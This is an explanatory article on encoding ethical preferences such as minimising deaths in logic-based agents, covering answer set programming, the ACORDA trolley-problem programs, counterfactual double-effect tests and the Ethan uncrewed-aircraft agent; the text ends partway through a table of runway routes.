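# Encoding ethical preferences, such as minimising deaths, in logic-based agents

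## How a program can hold a moral preference

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Some systems learn acceptable behaviour from examples, while others use moral preferences that a person has written in a formal language, such as a preference for options with fewer deaths. Researchers have tried the second approach, mostly in prototypes, for runaway trolleys, uncrewed aircraft, self-driving cars, medical decisions, smart homes and rescue robots. It is attractive because anyone who can read the language can see the preference, argue with it and change it, although how far this is true depends on the language and the reader.

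### Reasoners and agents

A symbolic reasoner is a program that draws conclusions by logical inference, using only explicit facts and rules. From the fact that a car is about to hit a pedestrian and the rule that anyone the car hits at this speed dies, it infers that the pedestrian will die. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that a programmer has to code even common sense explicitly, which is one reason these methods suit narrow domains where designers can foresee what kinds of decision will come up.

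*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the standard rule in logic programming, whose conclusion holds if certain conditions are true and certain others "can be safely assumed to be false". A reasoner assumes a condition is false whenever it cannot derive it, a convention known as negation as failure. This means that nobody has to list all the people who are not on the road. It also lets a rule hold by default until a new fact triggers an exception, which is how most moral rules seem to work. However, if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the reasoner assumes that the pedestrian isn't there.

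A reasoner only produces conclusions. To act on them, many systems in this field use a BDI agent, a program that acts by selecting plans and that its programmer describes in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's core cycle, in which it polls its environment, turns what it perceives into beliefs, and uses those beliefs to select actions. A belief here is an entry in a database and implies nothing about a mind. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (2021), the computer scientist Louise Dennis gives a minimal example of an agent with two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one.

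An encoding is the moral part of what someone writes for such a system, whether facts, rules, ranks or weights. Dennis and colleagues define an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, an encoding and the available actions, and returns the set of actions it recommends or allows. That set can contain several actions or none. The definition separates the encoding from the software that uses it, so people who change their minds about the ethics can in principle edit the encoding without changing the software.

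### Implicit and explicit ethics

Many machines behave well without containing any ethics that a person could edit. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), calls these implicit ethical agents. A cash machine has to hand out the right amount of money, and an aircraft has to warn its pilots when the ground is near. Their designers thought about safety and built in a fixed response. An explicit ethical agent has general principles that it applies to each situation, so it acts from ethics and "not merely according to ethics". Moor also describes a weaker category, which covers anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest category is full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will and are modelled on normal adult humans.

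The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not firm. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a machine which receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the action with the best total is no more an explicit utilitarian than a calculator is. On their account, an agent is explicitly ethical only if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour well and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose ethically.

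Their test is a problem for anyone who wants proofs, because it classes a system as implicit if someone has proved in advance that it will behave well. Most of the systems that researchers have verified would therefore count as implicit. They designed the test for questions of legal liability, where it makes some sense. Moor's criterion, that the program contains the principle and uses it to select an action, is more useful for working out how to write a preference down.

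A moral principle can get into a program in two main ways. In top-down design, people take an ethical theory or a code of conduct and translate it into a form a machine can apply. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from labelled cases or from rewards. Hybrids mix the two. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and found that most were top-down, with hybrids making up a little under a quarter. Charisi and colleagues doubt that bottom-up design avoids the need to choose a moral theory, since someone still has to decide which features of the data the learner uses. If it is given data on consequences but never on motives, its moral theory has in effect been chosen for it.

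### Why write the preference out

One alternative is to include the ethics in the objective the system already maximises, alongside journey time or fuel. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) gives two objections to this. Small changes to such an objective can produce large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, and blending a task with an ethical theory requires conversions between things that have no common measure. For example, designers would have to decide how many minutes of delay equal a broken arm. A separate encoding does not necessarily answer that question, but it makes whatever answer the designers gave explicit, so that others can find it.

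In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) reject the common claim that the people affected by a top-down system can "sign off" its values and their order, after which the system counts as correct by construction and needs no further checking. They had written a short, innocent-looking model for a smart home, and it would not evacuate the house in a fire.

Another reason to use logic is explanation. Dyoub and colleagues argue that even verified good behaviour does not justify trust unless the system can also give its reasons. A logic program can give reasons of a sort, namely the conditions of the rule that led to its conclusion. For example, an agent that swerved can report that it derived two deaths on one side and one on the other.

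Model checking automatically proves that a property holds in every possible run of a system's model. For the two-rule agent that Dennis describes, the checker goes through all four combinations of obstacle and path and confirms that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. This property concerns only what the agent believes and tries to do, so the proof still holds if a camera misses the obstacle. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, note that the literature tends to assume, usually without saying so, that complex and nuanced information about the situation reaches the reasoner.

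According to Dennis and Fisher, researchers can prove two kinds of properties. They can show that the program implements its encoding correctly, typically by proving that it always picks the least bad option according to that encoding. They can also test the encoding itself by choosing scenarios where people agree on the right action and checking that the system takes it. Only the second method tests whether the encoding is good, and it covers only the scenarios that someone thought of.

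### The collision example and three moral theories

A small case makes it possible to compare encodings. A car cannot stop. If it goes straight on, it kills pedestrians A and B. If it steers left, it kills C, a bystander on the pavement. If it steers right, it hits a barrier and kills D, its only passenger. The outcomes are certain, and each person either dies or is unharmed. Real crashes are much less clear-cut, but the case keeps the facts fixed so that only the encodings vary. Dennis and Slavkovik open their survey with a similar case, in which a car with failed brakes in a tunnel can hit road workers or the wall.

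Act utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the available one with the best overall consequences. If every death is equally bad and nothing else counts, straight on is wrong and left and right are equally good, so the theory does not determine whether C or D should die.

Deontology holds that duty requires or forbids some actions, at least partly regardless of their results. Which actions those are depends on the duties someone writes down. A duty never to steer at a person who was in no danger rules out steering left, since C was safe on the pavement. A duty never to take any action that kills rules out steering left or right, and it also rules out going straight on if leaving the wheel alone counts as an action. Philosophers haven't settled whether it does, so whoever encodes the duty has to decide.

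Under the doctrine of double effect, harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect but not as an aim or a means. Steering left seems to pass because C's death does nothing to save A and B, who would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Pushing C in front of the car to slow it down would fail because the harm to C would be the means of saving them. The formal conditions are stricter than this sketch, and they caused unexpected trouble for the designers of the smart home.

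A reasoner needs different inputs for each of the three theories. Act utilitarianism requires only a list of outcomes and their values. Deontological rules require information about what type of action each option is and who was already in danger. Double effect requires a causal model of the situation and a record of what the agent intends, which is a lot more to specify correctly.

In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, about half of the machines used a single type of theory. Of these, fifteen were deontological and nine were consequentialist, and nearly all the consequentialist ones were act utilitarian. Virtue ethics holds that a good action is one that shows good character. No machine relied on it alone, presumably because character is hard to turn into rules about actions.

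### Three ways to write "minimise deaths"

Even with the theory settled, "minimise deaths" can take at least three forms, and they do not mean the same thing.

A hard constraint can limit deaths but does not minimise them, because it removes an option without comparing it to the alternatives. In the collision example, the constraint "nobody may die" removes all three options, so the reasoner has nothing to return. If the agent then leaves the wheel alone, the car goes straight on and kills two people, which is the worst available result. The looser constraint "no more than one death" removes straight on and keeps left and right. This is the wanted answer, but only because whoever set the limit knew the case in advance. If every option killed at least two people, the looser constraint would also remove them all. If one option killed nobody and another killed one person, it would allow both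 without ranking them.

A weighted preference gives each harm a number, such as 10 for a death and 1 for an injury, and the agent chooses the option with the lowest total. A ranked, or lexicographic, preference orders harms so that no amount of a lesser harm can outweigh a graver one. The agent compares deaths first and considers injuries only between options that tie on deaths.

| Option | Who dies | "No more than one death" | Weighted total | Ranked (deaths, injuries) |
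|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | A and B | removed | 20 | (2, 0) |
| Left | C | allowed | 10 | (1, 0) |
| Right | D | allowed | 10 | (1, 0) |

On these facts all three forms agree, and all three leave a tie between the bystander and the passenger. The weighted and ranked preferences can disagree once injuries are counted. Suppose that in a different crash one option kills one person and the other injures eleven. The weighted totals are 10 and 11, so the weighted preference selects the death. With ten injuries it would be indifferent. The ranked preference compares deaths first and then injuries, so it compares (1, 0) with (0, 11) and selects the injuries because that option has fewer deaths. It would do the same with ten injuries or 1,100.

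Giving a death more weight raises the threshold, but enough injuries can still outweigh it. If a death counts as 1,000 and an injury as 1, it takes 1,001 injuries. But if no more than fifty people are ever within reach of the car, a weight of 51 leads to the same decisions as ranking deaths strictly above injuries. The choice between a weight and a ranking therefore matters most where the number of lesser harms has no obvious limit, or where an injury can be anything from a bruise to paralysis.

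I don't think either form is plainly the right one for injuries and deaths in general.

A programmer who gives harms numerical weights has to defend a choice of how many lost limbs count as much as one death. Ranking deaths above injuries avoids that choice, but the programmer then has to defend the view that no number of lost limbs outweighs a death. Tolmeijer and colleagues list both difficulties among the field's standing problems. They note that an order of importance among rules can be difficult to determine, and that adding up the consequences may be inappropriate even when each one has a number.

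### One line of answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Each such set is an answer set, and in a decision problem each one describes an option together with what follows from it. The collision example takes six lines:

```
{ choose(straight); choose(left); choose(right) } = 1.
dies(a) :- choose(straight).
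dies(b) :- choose(straight).
dies(c) :- choose(left).
dies(d) :- choose(right).
:~ dies(P). [1@2,P]
```

The top line makes the solver pick exactly one option. The next four lines define who dies under which option, where `:-` means "if". These five lines have three answer sets, one per option, and the last line encodes the moral preference.

In the line `:~ dies(P). [1@2, P]`, the sign `:~` opens a weak constraint, a condition to avoid where possible. (With `:-` in its place and no brackets, the line would be the hard constraint "nobody may die", and the program would have no answer sets.) The condition is `dies(P)`, where the capital letter marks P as a variable that stands for anyone. The brackets hold the penalty. *CNL2ASP* (2023), a paper on translating controlled English into ASP, reads `[w@l]` as "weight w at level l", where the weight is the penalty for violating the condition and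 the level is its priority. The final P labels each penalty with the person it belongs to. The whole line means "for each person who dies, add a penalty of 1 at priority level 2".

ASP expresses ranks as levels. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the language standard, under which the solver compares total penalties at the highest level first and considers a lower level only when all the higher ones are equal. Adding `:~ injured(P). [1@1,P]` would give the table's ranked preference, with deaths at level 2 and injuries at level 1. Putting both lines at the same level, with a weight of 10 for deaths and 1 for injuries, would give the weighted preference.

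In the collision example, the program assigns a cost of 2 to going straight on and a cost of 1 to going left or right. Left and right are both optimal, so a solver that has to return a single answer may return either. The choice between C and D then depends on how the solver happens to be implemented, unless someone adds a further preference.

If the last P is removed, so that the line ends in `[1@2]`, it is still valid ASP and still looks like a penalty of 1 for each death. But under the standard, the solver collects the penalties into a set before adding them up, and a set holds identical entries only once. With the P, going straight on produces the entries (1@2, a) and (1@2, b), which sum to 2. Without it, both deaths produce the same entry, (1@2), and the sum is 1. All three options then have the same penalty, so the program no longer prefers killing one person to killing two.

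Potassco's *How do optimization statements work?* (2016), a help page from the makers of the solver clingo, illustrates the same rule with a toy program. Four costs of 2, 2, 1 and 2 all apply, but two of them carry the same label, so the total is 5 and not 7. The rule is useful when a person would die both from the impact and from the fire, because labelling the cost with the person alone counts that death only once. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) uses a simpler definition that adds up the weight of every violated constraint. On that definition the line without the P would count both deaths, so the line's meaning depends on a convention that isn't written in it.

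The mistake would also be easy to miss in testing. The line without the P correctly encodes a different preference, that no deaths are better than some. Both versions select the option that kills nobody whenever there is one. The version without the P goes wrong only when every option kills someone and the numbers differ, which are the cases "minimise deaths" is meant to handle.

### Readable by whom

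Dyoub and colleagues describe logic rules as easy for humans to understand. Whether they are depends on the reader, and "human-readable" can mean at least three things.

"Readable" can mean readable by a logician, who knows the conventions of the language and would notice the missing P. It can also mean readable by a domain expert, such as a road-safety engineer, who is well placed to judge whether ten injuries should equal one death but has no reason to know how a solver treats identical entries. Or it can mean readable by the public, including the people who will be inside the car or in front of it, who may have views on whether C and D should count alike. Charisi and colleagues make a similar division by role. Designers, users and regulators (with insurers) all need assurance about a system's ethics, but their technical expertise varies, and no clear method has emerged for representing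 the requirements to all of them. An encoding can be readable to one group but not the others, and a sign-off provides assurance only to the extent that the signer understands the line.

The obvious remedy is to translate the formal line into English. The documentation page *Weak Constraints* gives a grammar for this, in which a preference opens with "It is preferred", continues with a phrase such as "as little as possible", and has a low, medium or high priority. A domain expert could read that far more easily than `[1@2,P]`. How well people understand such sentences is an empirical question, discussed with the traffic rules in controlled English.

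A ranked preference stated in ordinary English can also be misread. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry planned a basic ethical policy for car designers under which property damage always takes precedence over personal injury. The ministry surely meant that a car should damage property rather than injure a person, but a reader who takes "precedence" to mean "matters more" will get the opposite rule.

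## The trolley problem as a logic program

The six-line program for the collision example counts only deaths, so it cannot distinguish between ways of killing. Most people do, and the standard evidence is a pair of cases from moral philosophy in which the death counts are the same but people usually reach different verdicts.

### The switch and the footbridge

A trolley whose driver has fainted is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. Hank is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one man. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case in a 1967 paper on abortion and the doctrine of double effect, though in her version the driver makes the choice. She used it and several other cases to test whether the doctrine explains people's judgments about harm, and concluded that the difference between injuring people and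 failing to help them explains more.

In the footbridge variant, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added later, Ian is on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. If Ian shoves the man off, he dies and the five live. Most people say that Hank may throw the switch and that Ian may not shove the man. Double effect fits both answers, since the death on the side track is a side effect, while on the bridge the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley.

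In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to reproduce these answers in a logic program. They count a decision as appropriate if most people make it. The answers come from studies in which people from very different populations responded similarly to six trolley cases, usually without being able to state the rule they were following. A program could match these answers and still be wrong, because the respondents could be wrong.

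### Generating the options

Their system, ACORDA, uses prospective logic programming, in which a program works out several possible futures and selects among them. It generates the futures by abduction. Abduction usually means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that explains it, as a doctor reasons from a rash to measles. In ACORDA, the hypotheses are actions. The programmer lists the actions the program may assume without proof, and the system computes a scenario for each allowed choice. A scenario contains the assumed action and everything that follows from it, much like an answer set.

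A general rule determines what the program may assume:

`consider(A) <- expect(A), not expect_not(A).`

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and A stands for any action. The word `not` is negation as failure. The program may therefore try out an action if the situation makes it available and there is no reason to exclude it. Hank's situation consists of three facts (`side_track`, `on_side(john)` and `human(john)`) and these rules:

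| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `expect(watching).` | Standing by is always available. |
| `train_straight <- consider(watching).` | If Hank stands by, the trolley goes straight on. |
| `end(die(5)) <- train_straight.` | If it goes straight on, the scenario ends with five deaths. |
| `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.` | Throwing the switch is available if there is a side track. |
| `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).` | If Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns. |
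| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.` | If it turns and a human X is on the side track, it kills one person. |
| `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).` | If it turns and kills N people, the five live and the N killings are not intentional. |

Two more lines make the actions mutually exclusive, so the system computes two scenarios. Standing by ends in `end(die(5))`, and throwing the switch ends in `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`. The prefix `ni_` means "not intentional", and `i_` means "intentional".

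Ian's program keeps the rules for standing by. In place of the switch it has `expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X).`, which makes anything near Ian available for shoving. Other rules put the shoved object on the track, stop the trolley if the object is heavy, and record one death if it is human. The ending comes from this rule:

`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

Under one rule, if a human X stops the trolley and N people die, the five live and the N killings are intentional. A similar rule for inanimate objects instead produces `ni_kill(N)`, which marks the killings as unintentional.

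### The ban and the count

The moral part of the program has two steps, and the first is a ban on intentional killing:

```
falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
```

`falsum` stands for a contradiction, and no scenario may contain one, so the program discards any scenario that saves the five through an intentional killing. This is a hard constraint that applies no matter how many lives the killing would save. Another constraint, `falsum <- not observed_end.`, discards scenarios that never reach an ending, so that there is always an outcome to compare.

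The second step compares deaths among the scenarios that are left. In the compact notation that Pereira and Saptawijaya later added, one half of it is:

`elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]), N > K.`

This half of the preference eliminates a scenario in which N people die because the agent stands by, if another scenario saves them but involves K unintended killings and N is greater than K. The other half eliminates the scenario with the K killings if N is less than or equal to K, so the agent stands by when the numbers are equal.

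In Hank's case, neither scenario contains `i_kill`, so the ban on it eliminates neither. The preference for fewer deaths then eliminates standing by, which results in five deaths rather than one, so the verdict is to throw the switch.

In Ian's case, John is next to him, and shoving John puts him on the track. John is heavy, so he stops the trolley. He is also human, so the scenario ends in `i_kill(1)` and the ban removes it. Standing by is the only scenario left, so there is no other death count to compare it with. The verdict is to let the five die, and it would be the same with five thousand people on the track.

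Ian's program has to apply the ban before it counts deaths. If it started with a plain count of deaths, it would eliminate standing by, since five deaths are worse than one. The ban would then eliminate the shove, and no scenario would be left.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also varied the footbridge case to test how flexible the encoding was. With both a man and a rock near Ian, the program correctly selects shoving the rock. When they left it open whether a man or a rock was there, the general count failed because it compares every scenario with every other. It would eliminate standing by when only the man is there, because shoving the rock is better, even though that scenario has no rock. For this variant alone, they replaced the count with a rule that eliminates letting the five die when a rock is at hand, and the program then gives the intended answers.

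The loop case is harder. The side track curves back to the five, and the trolley will reach them unless it hits a heavy man standing on the loop. His body is the means of saving them, so double effect forbids throwing the switch, and the survey summary that Pereira and Saptawijaya used also lists it as impermissible. But their paper *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* cites a psychology study in which 56% of respondents found it permissible, and reports that most moral philosophers agree. Majority opinion is therefore not a stable target for an agent to match, at least in this case.

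The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the principle of triple effect to allow for the loop. It permits an action that someone performs because a harm will occur, but not one performed in order to make the harm occur. ACORDA can switch to this principle by changing one line of the ban:

`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).`

The label `placing_hitting` marks an ending in which someone first pushed the man onto an empty loop. If he was already standing there, the ending is labelled `standing_hitting` and the ban does not apply. People hope an explicit encoding will let them swap one moral theory for another by editing a single line. That works here because the programmer had already given the two endings different names.

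### Whether the answer is built in

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that ACORDA's programs contain the moral answer they appear to derive. The switch and footbridge cases differ in whether the killing is intentional, and the programmer settles this by writing `ni_kill` or `i_kill` into the rules. Berreby et al. add that every new case needs a new program, and that the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` don't show that a killing is intentional, since they could equally describe an accident. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, make much the same criticism.

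The objection is correct for Hank's program, because the rule that produces `ni_kill` has no condition about how the man's death relates to the rescue. If someone turned the side track into a loop without changing the rule, the program would still classify the killing as unintended and throw the switch.

This objection is weaker against Ian's program, which derives the label from facts about whether the thing that stops the trolley is human. Nearly the same pair of rules also handles two other cases. The ban rules out a switch that drops a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, but allows a switch that collapses the bridge under him, because then the bridge stops the trolley. So these programs contain a small theory of intention, in which a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley. The theory gives the expected answers in the cases the programmers wrote it for, but it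 applies only to trolley problems.

Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer states the link between an action and its consequences. This seems to ask too much, because someone has to write down what causes what in any symbolic program, including their own, which infers from a causal model whether a harm served as a means. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) also hold that programs of this type cannot compare ethical theories, although the loop case does compare two. They are right, however, that ACORDA mixes the moral classification into the description of the events, so a reader cannot check one without the other.

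### Replacing the label with a counterfactual

*Logic programming systems affording morality experiments* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) describes two systems besides ACORDA. Probabilistic EPA adds probabilities for moral reasoning about uncertain actions. QUALM adds counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. It also adds ways to update a program and reuse results already computed.

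The counterfactuals may answer the objection, because they let the program work out whether a harm is a means. The program checks whether the goal would still have come about without the harm. If it would not, the harm was a cause of the goal, and double effect forbids the action. If it would, the harm was a side effect.

Pereira and Saptawijaya compute the answer in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl but without his probabilities. The program first uses abduction to find the action that explains both the harm and the goal. It then makes the harm false by intervention, which blocks the rules that would produce it and leaves the other rules unchanged. Finally, it checks whether the goal still follows.

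Their main examples are two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians, which terrifies the enemy into ending the war. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war, and kills the same number of civilians nearby. In the program for the terror bomber, a chain of rules leads from the bombing through the killings and the terror to the end of the war. If the killings are made false, the war no longer ends. In the program for the tactical bomber, the end of the war follows from the loss of the military target. The war still ends if the killings are made false, so the bombing passes.

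The same test sorts the switch and the footbridge without any label for intention. Each case needs two rules:

```
% switch
saved <- diverted.
hit <- diverted, man_on_side.

% footbridge
saved <- hit.
hit <- shoved.
```

If `hit` is made false, the five are still saved in the switch case because the trolley still turns, but they die in the footbridge case because nothing stops the trolley. QUALM's method therefore answers the objection as far as the labels are concerned.

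The programmer still has to write the causal rules and choose which harm to ask about, and the verdict can depend on that choice. Suppose someone adds `dies <- hit.` to the footbridge program and asks about the man's death instead of the collision. If `dies` is false and `hit` is true, the five are still saved, since a heavy man stops the trolley whether or not he survives. The death then counts as a side effect, and shoving him becomes permissible. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In their encoding of the loop, Pereira and Saptawijaya ask about the man being hit, which gives the verdict double effect should give. But nothing in the logic requires them to choose that event.

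Back-up causes are another difficulty. Berreby and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet she plainly shattered it. Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss a similar case in which two allied countries bomb civilians together, and either country's killings would be enough to end the war. They treat the countries as a single agent and ask what would have happened if neither had killed anyone. The war would have gone on, so the bombing is impermissible. But if they asked about either country's killings alone, the war would have ended anyway, and that country's bombing would be judged permissible. To get the right verdict, the programmer has to know in advance that the two sets of killings must be considered together.

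### Which theory goes first

ACORDA combines a deontological rule with a utilitarian one by applying them in a fixed order. In 2018 another group of researchers built E-STIT, a logic that lets the designer choose the order. It takes two rankings of the possible outcomes, one by duty and one by utility, and uses the secondary ranking only to break ties in the primary one.

The researchers' example has two hospital robots. One could end the life of a patient on life support, whose organs would save several other people. The other could delay an expensive painkiller for a second patient to save the hospital money. The utilities, averaged over the two robots, are 1.5 if both act, 1 if only the painkiller is delayed, 0.5 if only the killing happens, and 0 if neither acts. Judged by duty, the best outcome is that neither acts and the worst is that both do. The two outcomes in which only one robot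 acts are tied, which is odd, since only one of them involves a killing.

With duty first, neither robot acts. Utility only breaks the tie between the mixed outcomes, ranking the late painkiller above the killing. With utility first, one robot kills its patient and the other withholds the drug. All four utilities are different, so there are no ties and the ranking by duty has no influence. Totals built from many numbers are seldom exactly equal, so a designer who puts utility first and expects duty to act as a safeguard will probably find that it almost never applies.

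E-STIT ranks outcomes, so it always leaves the agent at least one option, unlike the constraint "nobody may die", which ruled out every option in the collision example. ACORDA's ban on intentional killing could in principle also rule out every option, but in the trolley programs standing by never counts as an intentional killing, so it is always permitted under the ban.

### The collision example in ACORDA

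For the car that cannot stop, going straight on takes the place of standing by, and `save_men` now means that A and B live:

```
expect(straight).
expect(left).
expect(right).
end(die(2)) <- consider(straight).
end(save_men,ni_kill(1)) <- consider(left).
end(save_men,ni_kill(1)) <- consider(right).
```

With lines that make the three actions exclusive, the system computes three scenarios. Neither C's death nor D's helps save A and B, so both get the prefix `ni_` and the ban rules out none of the scenarios. Going straight on causes two deaths and turning either way causes one, so the death count eliminates going straight on. Left and right remain tied, as in the ASP program.

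The two programs reach that tie differently. The ASP program adds up the deaths for left and for right and gets equal totals. ACORDA never compares left with right, because its two counting rules only compare standing by with acting. Suppose that the car could also steer into a hedge and kill nobody. The ASP program would choose the hedge. ACORDA's rules would eliminate going straight on but keep left, right and the hedge, with no preference among them. The trolley cases could not show this difference, because the ban permits at most one way of acting in each of them. Adding a rule of the same form that compares one way of acting with another would fix the problem.

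The programs also disagree if B is not on the road. Every option then kills one person, and the ASP program ranks all three equally. The ACORDA program defaults to standing by when the numbers are equal, so the car goes straight on and kills A. The encoding presupposes that leaving the wheel alone is not killing, since it records A's death as `die` and the deaths of C and D as `kill`.

The choice between C and D depends just as much on a label. If a programmer believed that steering at someone on the pavement amounts to using that person, and so wrote `i_kill(1)` for left, the ban would remove that option and the car would hit the barrier, killing its passenger.

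## An unmanned aircraft that ranks ethical concerns

The programmer of a trolley case knows every option before the program runs, but an aircraft in service can end up in situations that nobody wrote a plan for, because brakes fail and other pilots behave erratically. People trust human pilots to cope with such situations, and to break the Rules of the Air (the legal code for flying) if necessary to save a life. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried to give an uncrewed aircraft the same discretion in a form that a regulator could check before certifying it.

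Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote the agent in Ethan, a language they made by adding ethical concerns to Gwendolen, an existing belief-desire-intention (BDI) language. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), describes an agent that provably executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". That qualification applies to all the proofs below.

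### When the agent considers ethics

An Ethan agent reasons about ethics only if no plan in its library applies, or if it has tried the plans that do apply and none has worked. In ordinary flight, it uses the library's plans, which its programmer supplies. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical by default because someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air. Ethan records each plan the agent uses for a goal and prevents it from choosing that plan for the same goal again.

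When the agent runs out of plans, it sends an external planner its current goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the situation. The planner returns new plans, each with a note of the concerns it risks violating. The agent executes the most ethical plan, and if that fails, it tries the next most ethical. The agent could also send the planner its ranking of the concerns and let the planner choose, but the designers preferred to keep the ranking private.

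The prototype has no general planner. For each scenario, the designers hard-coded a stand-in that returns a fixed set of plans and lists the concerns each one violates. The prototype therefore tests only the choice among plans that a person has described by hand. The lists of violated concerns serve a similar purpose to the `ni_kill` and `i_kill` labels in ACORDA, but they record what an aircraft might hit, which is easier to check than whether a killing is intentional.

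### Concerns and policies

A formal concern is abstract, such as "do not harm people", and a substantive concern is the formal one applied to a particular context. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. An ethical policy ranks concerns by how unethical it is to violate them. Dennis and colleagues use four formal concerns, listed here from most to least serious: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property.

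In the prototype, each phase of flight is one context, and the aircraft is always in exactly one. The programmer skips the translation from formal to substantive concerns and writes the substantive policy directly, in entries of the form `E(c, φ, i)`. Each entry means that in context c, the outcome φ would violate a concern of rank i. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

The substantive policy is supposed to refine the formal one, but in two of the three scenarios it doesn't. The formal policy ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while the substantive policies for the runway and low-fuel scenarios rank damage to the aircraft as the least serious concern. This changes none of the verdicts, but it suggests that a regulator who had approved only the formal policy would not know which ranking the aircraft was using.

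Ethan's concerns are soft constraints, which the agent may violate if every other plan is worse. By contrast, the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group designed for military robots vetoes any plan that breaks a prohibition. A veto can leave an agent with no permitted action, as the constraint "nobody may die" did in the collision example. Ethan returns a plan whenever the planner supplies one, however bad that plan is.

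The assumption that only one context applies at a time matters because the agent may otherwise be unable to choose between plans. Suppose that two contexts overlap, and one policy ranks φ2 above φ1 while the other ranks φ3 above φ1. Nothing determines whether φ2 or φ3 is worse, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates φ2 and one that violates φ3. Dennis and colleagues left overlapping contexts, and contexts that the designers had not foreseen, to future work.

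### The plan order

The agent compares two plans, p and q, by the concerns they violate. Let n(p, k) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. The agent finds the highest rank k at which n(p, k) and n(q, k) differ, and the plan with the smaller number at that rank is more ethical. If the numbers are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. This is a ranked preference like the one introduced for deaths and injuries, with one level for each rank in the policy.

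This is evidently the intended definition, but its first clause contains an error as printed. The clause is meant to cover the case where one plan violates a graver concern than any the other violates. Instead, it requires the worse plan to violate a concern that outranks every concern that same plan violates. No concern outranks itself, so the clause can never apply. It should compare the worse plan's concern with those the better plan violates.

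The misprint is harmless because the second clause already covers everything the broken clause was meant to cover. The second clause requires a rank at which the better plan violates fewer concerns, and zero is fewer than one.

Dennis later summarised the order in a way that changes which plan is better in some cases. In the summary, each plan is first judged by the worst concern that it violates and the other plan does not. If these are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns in total is worse. Suppose one plan hits a pedestrian and a dog, and another hits a different pedestrian, a lamp post and a kerb. The second plan is better under the 2013 order because the dog outranks the lamp post and the kerb, but the first is better under the summary because it violates two concerns instead of three.

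### Brake failure on the runway

The best-known scenario comes from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. An uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

The agent learns of the failure through a belief rule:

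`B all_well :- ~B brakesCompleteFailure`

Under this rule, the agent believes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. This is negation as failure again, and if the sensors miss the fault, the ethical part never starts. If they detect it, the ordinary plans stop applying and the planner returns three routes. One of them looks like this:

`+!missionComplete : {B brakesCompleteFailure} <- enactRoute(turn_left); [φ1, φ2]`

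When the agent has the goal of completing the mission and believes the brakes have failed, it can use this plan, which sends the control system a command to turn left. The brackets list the concerns the plan risks violating. The table gives all three routes, with the ranks from the paper's text and from its program listing.

| Route | Concerns at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
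| Left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

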